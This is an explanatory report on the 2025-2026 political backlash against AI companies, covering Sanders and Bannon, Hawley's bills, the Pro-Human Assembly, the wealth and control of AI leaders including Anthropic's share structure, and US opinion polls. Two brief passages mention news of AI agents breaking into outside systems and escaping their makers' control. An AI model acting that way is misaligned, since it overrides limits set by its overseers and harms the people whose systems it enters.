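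He expects AI companies to repeat this. In his account, the oligarchs say China is ahead, so they must grow and the government must not break them up. Then they ask for public money. He said they wanted a $500 billion bailout, but later in the same interview he said $500 million. The larger figure matches Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025. Stargate was a plan to invest private money, so Bannon was wrong to call it a bailout.

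His worry looked more reasonable in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might guarantee the company's borrowing for chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers. But a company can expect a rescue without asking for one if its collapse would do enough damage to the economy.

### The quarrel on the right

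Bannon's opponents on the right are the "tech right", the investors and founders who allied with Trump around the 2024 election. Andreessen, a leading example, described his move from left to right and his case for technology in an interview with the Hoover Institution, a conservative research center at Stanford. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that technology makes workers more productive, which raises wages and creates new kinds of work, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths it could have prevented.

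Vice President JD Vance, who once worked for Thiel, gave the most direct reply to the populists in March 2025, at a conference that Andreessen's firm hosted. He said he belonged to both the populist and the technologist camps. He argued that cheap foreign labor had hurt workers and made companies lazy about innovation, so both camps should want fewer immigrants and more machines. This answers Bannon on visas, but on AI the argument holds only if people keep finding jobs that machines cannot do more cheaply, which Bannon doubts.

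The populists had an early victory in Congress. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. War Room campaigned against the provision, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Bannon and his allies have had less success with Trump. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the signatories compared such models to nuclear systems and aircraft, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. The prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race through light regulation, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Fortune reported that within days Trump shelved a planned executive order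 on AI after technology billionaires lobbied him.

Bannon's side has strong support among conservative activists. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, Shyam Sankar of Palantir was almost alone in defending AI, according to press reports collected in *Excerpts on AI*. Michael Toscano, a family policy researcher, proposed working with labor unions because they had long experience with technological change. Bannon closed the conference by saying that AI might have "tremendous upsides", but he called the downside a bottomless pit.

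### Josh Hawley

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has turned much of this into bills. He told the same conference that transhumanism was incompatible with American ideals, and that the government should inspect the most advanced AI systems. Later that month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit such systems to a Department of Energy testing program before release, and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization.

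Hawley's other main concern is children. In August 2025 he opened an investigation of Meta after Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with minors. In September he chaired a hearing at which Matthew Raine testified about his 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Raine's family had sued OpenAI. Hawley and Blumenthal then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Hawley also proposed, with Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, that companies report to the government how many workers they lay off because of AI.

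Hawley therefore already writes AI bills with the other party, something Bannon and Sanders have only talked about doing. His bills are much narrower than Sanders's.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, brought Bannon and Sanders together. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel, none of whom knew who else was coming until they arrived. Union officials and progressives who had urged Sanders to run for president sat with church leaders and pro-Trump commentators, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

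On March 4 the institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it. The signers include Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, the Microsoft executive whose forecast about white-collar work Sanders quotes as a warning.

The signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. They oppose bailouts for AI companies and legal personhood for AI systems. They also want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause a catastrophe.

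The declaration leaves out most of what divides the left from the right. It has no clause on China, immigration or who should own the companies, and its clause on sharing the gains broadly does not mention taxes. The AFL-CIO's technology institute supported the declaration's "spirit" but added a separate statement on collective bargaining and on giving workers a say in how employers use AI.

The Pro-Human Assembly took place on September 15, 2026, at a Washington hotel a few blocks from the White House. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), and C-SPAN carried it live. Over the preceding weekend, Amodei had promised to slow Anthropic's most advanced work, and Altman and Musk had endorsed the idea. The day before the assembly, Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax".

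Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed speakers from across politics and outside it. The program included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Greg Casar, who had announced the superintelligence ban with Sanders. It also included Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears, also spoke. Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children without accepting a bad AI law in exchange.

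The institute's experts spoke about automated weapons and superintelligence. Judd discussed bias against women, and two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves.

Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He asked AI executives to stop funding super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that oppose candidates who want strict rules. He welcomed the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but said they were not enough, because a driver racing toward a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas.

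Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). He said the AI executives wanted to "socialize all the risk", including the cost of any bailout, and keep the profits. He told the audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

### Where the two men part

Both men blame a small group of billionaires, but for different reasons. Sanders objects to private ownership of a technology that will affect everyone, so he would distrust even a patriotic billionaire. Bannon mostly objects to these particular owners, whom he considers globalist, irreligious and disloyal.

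Bannon and Sanders both said that Musk was wrong about H-1B visas. In January 2025 Sanders argued that companies used them to replace well-paid Americans with cheaper workers who could not easily leave their jobs. He wanted to make the visas more expensive and the jobs better paid, while Bannon wanted the foreign workers to go home.

Bannon and Sanders disagree most clearly about China. Sanders urged Trump to use his summit with President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home. He would stop the sale and smuggling of chips and the theft of American technology.

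Both proposals would weaken the industry's argument that America cannot slow down because China will not. On War Room, Amy Kremer, the conservative activist who now leads Humans First, complained that everyone answers any concern about AI with the need to beat China (transcript in StationLM's *Episode 5289*). A treaty would end the race if both sides kept to it, but each would need a way to check the other's data centers. A quarantine would not depend on trust, but China already makes its own chips and capable models. A quarantine would also give Beijing less reason to cooperate, which makes the two plans hard to combine.

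They also disagree about who should act. Sanders wants Congress to pass a law. Bannon expects a law to be "enormously complicated and take a while", so he wants Trump to issue an executive order. An order would be quicker, but the next president could revoke it, and courts might not let a president require licenses for AI models without authority from Congress. Bannon's plan also depended on Trump, who had rejected new rules the day before. Sanders needs votes from Republicans, whose House speaker, Mike Johnson, said on the day of the assembly that a moratorium would lose the race.

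Sanders told the audience that Trump's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing". Bannon acknowledged that he and Sanders had a "quite different opinion" of the president and said they were trying to rise above partisanship. Because of this difference, Sanders can treat Trump as one of the oligarchs' allies, while Bannon has to argue that bad advisers and donors are misleading a good president.

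Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, while Bannon's May letter concerned only testing and approval. Bannon does not oppose state seizure in principle. In June 2025, when Musk and Trump fell out, he urged Trump to take over SpaceX under a Korean War-era law. He also calls for higher taxes on the wealthy on his show, as Inskeep noted. The two come closest on superintelligence, because the declaration Bannon signed would prohibit it on conditions similar to those Sanders favors.

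### Objections to the alliance

The fiercest attack from the left came from the World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), in which Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimizing fascists and diverting popular anger at Trump into a reactionary movement. He noted that the Future of Life Institute had taken money from the same class of people its speakers denounced. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Kishore also noted that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to a far-right Swedish news site. The institute has said that it dropped the grant after looking into the recipient.

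The donations do not show that billionaires direct the institute, which now campaigns against the work of Musk's own AI company. The objection to the people Sanders associated with is harder to answer. Bannon went to prison in 2024 for refusing to cooperate with the congressional investigation of Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Kremer, who also spoke, helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Some of the speakers asking for democratic control of AI had tried to keep a defeated president in office.

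Critics on the right suspect that the movement is a front for liberal donors. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that took early funding from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued that the project's backers had repackaged a regulatory plan to sell it to conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported Kremer's reply that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and was already independent when she joined.

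The group's history also suggests that left and right find it easier to appear together than to run a joint organization. In March 2026 Joe Allen shared a platform in a New York church hall with Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known in the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later Humans First became a conservative organization under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working, and that a joint group "just wasn't going to work". But by September she was speaking at the assembly with union leaders.

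The alliance does not appear to have produced a joint bill or a vote. Sanders's partner on the superintelligence ban, Casar, is a fellow progressive, and so is Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. The organizers also used the assembly to launch a coalition of more than 50 groups that will lobby state legislatures when their sessions open in January 2027.

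## How much power do AI company leaders hold?

Sanders and Bannon both start from the claim that a few rich men hold power over AI that nobody gave them. The claim fits some of these men much better than others. Musk is about 45 times as rich as Amodei. Meta's shareholders cannot vote Zuckerberg out, but OpenAI's board once fired Altman.

### Wealth

| Leader | Estimated fortune, autumn 2026 | Main source |
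|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $908 billion | SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, and Tesla |
| Jeff Bezos | $378 billion | Amazon |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $212 billion | Meta |
| Larry Ellison | $204 billion | Oracle |
| Jensen Huang | $199 billion | Nvidia |
| Dario Amodei | about $20 billion | Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | about $3.4 billion | Helion (nuclear fusion), Reddit, Stripe |

The first five figures are Forbes estimates from September 2026, reported in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск знову очолив список найбагатших американців за версією Forbes* (2026). Musk's fortune had doubled in a year. The 400 richest Americans together had $8 trillion, up from $6.6 trillion.

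Altman would fall below that list's cutoff of $4.4 billion. He owns no OpenAI shares directly, according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that estimated the fortunes of people who got rich mainly from AI. His co-founder Greg Brockman does own shares and is worth about $26 billion.

Amodei became a multibillionaire on the public markets on November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that each of the company's seven founders was worth about $20 billion a day later. These are paper fortunes, since the founders cannot sell more shares for a year. The price had also fallen by about an eighth since the previous day's close.

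FutureSearch put the combined wealth of 148 leading AI figures at $463 billion, roughly half of Musk's wealth. It left out Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang because it considers their wealth incidental to AI. That is reasonable for Zuckerberg, who made his money from advertising, but hardly for Huang, since Nvidia earns about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centers. Musk is in between, since SpaceX bought his AI company in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, but much of the rest of his wealth comes from rockets, satellites and cars.

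Ellison's fortune shows how quickly AI can increase or reduce a person's wealth. Oracle's shares jumped in September 2025 on contracts with AI companies, especially OpenAI, and Ellison briefly became the richest person in the world by Bloomberg's count. A year later he was the seventh richest in the United States.

### Who can overrule them

Zuckerberg has the firmest control over his company. His Meta shares carry ten votes each, so he casts about 61 percent of the votes with about 13 percent of the equity and can elect the whole board. Outside investors have repeatedly backed proposals for one vote per share, but he has outvoted them. Share structures like Meta's are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*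 (Lichtenberg 2026).

Musk has had more voting control at SpaceX than at Tesla. Before SpaceX went public in the summer of 2026, he held about 42 percent of its equity and 79 percent of its votes, according to regulatory filings. Tesla has one vote per share, so its other shareholders can outvote him. But in November 2025, more than three-quarters of the votes supported a pay package that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company. Musk had said he did not want to build a "robot army" at Tesla without strong influence over it.

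Huang owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia and could in principle lose his job to a shareholder revolt. Bezos owns less than 10 percent of Amazon, and Ellison owns about 40 percent of Oracle. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, answers to the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company.

Anthropic has the most elaborate structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on October 26 in order to go public, divides its stock into five classes:

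- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Their holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- A company belonging to the seven founders holds the only Class F share. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.
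- Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on Anthropic's profits, so the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own.

Anthropic's seven founders can defeat a proposal even if every public shareholder votes for it. They decide among themselves how to cast the Class F share, and any four of them are enough, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they vote against the proposal, it loses by 50.1 percent to 49.9, and selling more shares to the public would not change that ratio. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public decides. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

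Replacing Amodei as chief executive would work differently, because the board oversees management and the trust picks most of the board. When Anthropic filed, the trust had four members and an empty seat. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. They do not run the company day to day. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they influence it mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

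Anthropic's trust is a real check on Amodei, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to a close reading by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also thinks the trust's members make it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Unlike Zuckerberg, Amodei can therefore lose a vote. But the people who could outvote him are his co-founders, including his sister Daniela, and directors chosen by the trust's four trustees, who are private citizens. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would choose their own successors. The structure keeps investors from forcing the company to put profit first, but it gives the public no more say than Meta's does.

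The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI and Microsoft holds 27 percent, but only the foundation appoints the company's board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Bracy (2026) objects in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share would let the foundation keep that power even if it sold its whole stake. Altman has no block of votes to protect him, although he sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025.

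A board's formal power over a chief executive may count for less than it seems to. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered him a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there. He was back as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Anthropic's trustees have never tried to dismiss its chief executive, so nobody knows whether they could do so without being forced to reverse the decision.

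### Access to the White House

Of the AI company leaders, Elon Musk got closest to government. For about four months in 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and canceled contracts, including at agencies that regulated his companies. He served without Senate confirmation and kept his businesses. He then fell out with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts.

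Huang has the clearest record of asking for something and getting it. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would license the sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Trump had other reasons to relax the rules, since he was negotiating with Beijing over trade and rare minerals, but Huang had argued for this change.

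President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave much of the industry something Congress had refused it. Technology companies wanted federal preemption, a national law or order that would override state AI laws. The Senate had voted almost unanimously against one version, and Republican leaders had just failed to put another into the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

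David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, helped shape the order. The New York Times had reported that he still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI, though he disputed that he was profiting from his post. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and later that month New York's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

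By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business had all called for a slower pace of AI development, Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis*, but Trump refused. He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks, who had left government by then, answered that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed. On September 14 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

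Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump met AI executives at the White House and then held a press briefing with them outside the West Wing, with Amodei and Zuckerberg beside him. Amodei's company had sued the administration that spring. Gold (2026) had predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the administration was more likely to celebrate the executives than reprimand them, despite a weekend of news about AI agents breaking into outside systems. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) reported that by October 2 the industry was also preparing for a Democratic Congress.

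Trump's tone softened after the meeting, but his policy changed much less. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The executives may have helped change his tone, though he also had midterm elections to think about.

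### Does wealth move policy?

Individual episodes cannot show how often the rich get their way. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and identified which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

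Gilens and Page found that the preferences of affluent people, interest groups and average citizens each predicted policy when analyzed alone. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted about 18 percent of changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. Affluent people didn't get most of the changes they wanted, but they were good at preventing those they opposed.

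Newspapers reported that Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page had shown the United States to be an oligarchy, a conclusion they did not draw. Critics then questioned their finding that average citizens have little independent influence on policy. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that their model could make average citizens look powerless when they were not. He also noted that it explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns argued that the middle class and the affluent usually want similar things, so policy would look much the same whichever group the government listened to.

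J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the policy questions they studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Gilens and Page replied that it is "democracy by coincidence" if ordinary people get what they want only when richer people want it too.

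The study is weak evidence about AI leaders. Its data stop in 2002, and someone at the 90th income percentile made about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their influence. The finding on interest groups is more relevant, because AI companies lobby as other businesses do. So is the advantage held by those who want to stop a change. Basu considered consensus on federal AI rules almost unimaginable before early 2029. AI leaders who want no new rules get their way if that stalemate continues, while those who ask for rules, as Amodei does, have to overcome it.

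### What limits them

The leaders fight each other. In August 2026, Altman warned against a few powerful companies controlling AI and against trading away liberty for safety. In *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, TechRadar interpreted his remarks as a reference to Amodei. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has sued the company and Altman.

AI company leaders also depend on each other. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a deal that runs through 2029, according to The State of AI. One of Musk's main rivals is therefore also a large customer. Google, whose own models compete with Claude, reportedly holds about 14 percent of Anthropic. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are together worth about $316 billion, more than twice the combined holdings of Anthropic's founders. They have hardly any votes, but Anthropic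 needs the computing power they sell.

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, against roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing, by Mowshowitz's count. It therefore cannot ignore its investors and suppliers, or survive a long fall in revenue. This limits Amodei's power, though most of the limits come from other very rich people and companies.

The government is a stronger check on their power. In February 2026 the administration shut Anthropic out of federal contracts and declared it a supply-chain risk, which discourages other contractors from using its products. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). By then, the government had been punishing a leading AI developer for six months over its views on how the military should use its models.

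No leader controls the field, either. Anthropic grew more slowly than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz blames rival models and Anthropic's own unpopular releases. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has an estimated $44 billion, the most of anyone on FutureSearch's list, which leaves out Huang. Most large Chinese developers let anyone download and run their models, which weakens any American company that tries to restrict access or raise prices.

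### Who meets the tests

Musk comes closest to being an oligarch on Winters's definition. He is the richest American, firmly controls SpaceX, was the largest donor of the 2024 election and ran part of the government without being elected. He broke with Trump soon after leaving the government, but kept his fortune and his votes at SpaceX.

Zuckerberg also qualifies as an oligarch. Nobody can outvote him at Meta, and he has used his position to protect his wealth. In June 2026, Fortune reported that he had told Meta's directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions, and that the company responded with a new class of stock.

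Bezos, Ellison and Huang have fortunes on the same scale and have used their money or their companies politically. Bezos owns the Washington Post and stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024, which he defended as a way to restore trust in the press. Ellison financed his son's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS News, and Oracle took a stake in TikTok's American business in a deal Trump approved. Huang mainly uses his access to protect Nvidia's sales. Winters would count that as defending wealth, though large exporters commonly lobby for export licenses.

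Amodei meets the wealth test, at least on paper, but his co-founders or the trust's directors can overrule him, and the administration has treated him as an opponent for much of 2026. Altman is the hardest to classify. His $3.4 billion is far less than Musk's fortune but roughly 17,000 times the net worth of the median American household, about the ratio Winters gives for Rome's richest senators. His influence comes mostly from running OpenAI, and his board could in theory remove him again.

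All seven are largely free of democratic control over what they build, because Congress has passed few laws on advanced AI. None meets Aristotle's stricter test, which requires that the wealthy control the government. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked Washington to slow their industry down, and the president sided with the investors who wanted it to go faster.

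## Does the public see AI companies the way their critics do?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, as Sanders and Bannon do, and most expect AI to do more harm than good. They are much less sure what they think of individual leaders. In April 2026, half of American adults did not know who Dario Amodei was.

Pollsters measure worry about AI, distrust of AI companies, and dislike of particular leaders, which critics tend to treat as the same thing. Someone can fear losing their job to AI without blaming Sam Altman, or dislike Elon Musk for reasons unrelated to AI.

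### Worry about the technology

Sanders quotes three figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 55 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 70 percent thought it would reduce the number of jobs, and 5 percent believed the people or organizations leading its development represented their interests. Interviewers surveyed 1,397 randomly selected adults by telephone between March 19 and 23, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

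The first two figures had risen quickly from a year earlier, when 44 percent expected more harm than good and 56 percent expected fewer jobs, according to the trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The rise then stopped, at least for a while. In late September, after weeks of news about AI agents escaping their makers' control, 53 percent expected more harm than good.

Nearly four in ten American adults told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year before, Semafor reported. Attitudes had been improving for two years until then. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Both polls found opinion worsening, which is better evidence of a real change than either poll alone.

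Favorability ratings vary even more. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) covered in March, 26 percent viewed AI favorably and 46 percent negatively. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents took neither side, compared with fewer than a tenth of Navigator's. A month earlier, Navigator's figures had been 42 percent favorable and 51 percent unfavorable, so opinion also changes with the news.

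The October survey by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) has a larger sample of 2,545 adults and a margin of error of two points. It found that 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Only 2 percent chose "extremely good", while 17 percent chose "extremely bad" (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

The parties differ on AI, though less than on most subjects. In the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. Bannon's position is awkward because the Republicans most loyal to Trump are the group most comfortable with AI. In an April poll reported in Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 57 percent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favorably.

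Younger people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on society, but polls conflict on whether they are also more pessimistic about jobs. In an ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Quinnipiac found that 81 percent of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers. But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. The two jobs polls used different methods, and it is not clear which is right.

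Income matters most when people judge how AI will affect their own lives. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 60 percent of people in households earning under $50,000 expected more harm than good, compared with 41 percent of those in households earning over $200,000.

### Distrust of the companies

When Quinnipiac asked whether AI development "is being led by people or organizations that represent your interests", 5 percent of respondents said it was, 47 percent said it was not, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say. The share who felt represented had not changed since April 2025, but the share who felt unrepresented had risen from 37 percent, and the undecided share had fallen by about as much.

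People who feel they know more about AI are more likely to share the critics' view. Among those who felt they knew a great deal about it, 64 percent thought its leaders did not represent them. Among those who felt they knew hardly anything, 29 percent thought so, and most of the rest had no opinion. Familiarity with AI seems to make people more critical on this question, contrary to what companies often hope, though people who already distrust the industry may also read more about it.

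Republicans were less convinced than Democrats, by 35 percent to 54, but most Republicans didn't know and hardly any took the companies' side. Income made little difference, with 45 percent of people in the poorest households and 48 percent in the richest feeling unrepresented. Resentment of wealth would probably have produced a bigger gap.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that in September 45 percent of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent did not have much, and 24 percent had some or a lot. A November survey by the Pew Research Center asked about leaders of technology companies generally. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33 percent of adults had confidence in them to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about.

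Americans distrust most institutions, but that comparison suggests they distrust the technology industry even more. Ordinary companies that use AI are no more trusted, however. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent.

Members of both parties distrust the industry, according to a University of Southern California survey reported in Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). But in 2024 Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did, and by May 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta. Axios dates the shift to the change of president. Some Democrats may think less of the companies because their leaders had seats at Trump's inauguration.

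Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports the poll that comes closest to the critics' argument about power. Voters considered the big technology companies a greater threat to the country than the government, which is striking given that conservatives have campaigned against big government for decades.

### Dislike of particular leaders

Verasight, a polling company, asked 2,000 adults in April 2026 for their opinions of several technology executives. In August CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. The table combines the results of both polls.

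| Leader | Favorable | Unfavorable | Not familiar | Young adults who "don't trust" him on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 34% | 47% | 2% | 70% |
| Sam Altman | 18% | 28% | 31% | 69% |
| Dario Amodei | 12% | 13% | 50% | more than 75% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | – | – | – | 71% |

The first three columns come from Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). The last column comes from Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026) and, for Amodei, from The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

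In the April survey, adults who had an opinion of Amodei were evenly divided, but in the August survey, young people distrusted him more than they distrusted Musk. This is most likely because people who have never heard of an executive have no reason to trust him, so "don't trust" is the natural answer. Peter Thiel (79 percent) and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir (81 percent), were also distrusted more than the far more famous Zuckerberg. Part of this may be real dislike of Palantir, which sells data analysis to the military and immigration authorities. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, but only 35 percent trusted him.

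Nearly everyone knows who Musk is. In February 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of adults viewed him unfavorably and 42 percent favorably, with most Republicans favorable and most Democrats unfavorable. Majorities in both parties viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably, so he is a better common target for Sanders and Bannon than Musk is, although Musk fits the definition of an oligarch more closely.

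### Why people use what they distrust

AI use has grown along with the suspicion. In March 2026, 51 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year before. Only 21 percent thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 percent of Americans had used AI but only 23 percent used it regularly. Some of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from grouping people who have tried a chatbot with people who rely on one.

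People judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on everyone else. Half of the adults in the ABC poll thought AI was good for them personally, though most thought it was bad for society. The gap is wider on jobs. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of those with a job worried that AI would make their own obsolete, up from 21 percent in 2025. A worker who expects AI to eliminate other people's jobs gains nothing by refusing to use it, and may fall behind colleagues who use it.

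People can also use AI for low-stakes tasks without wanting its makers to run the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, found that regular users were markedly less negative than other people about AI's effects but no less negative about data centers. The survey covered 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to help than to hurt, by 57 percent to 16. Privacy was the worst, with 6 percent expecting a positive effect and 69 percent a negative one.

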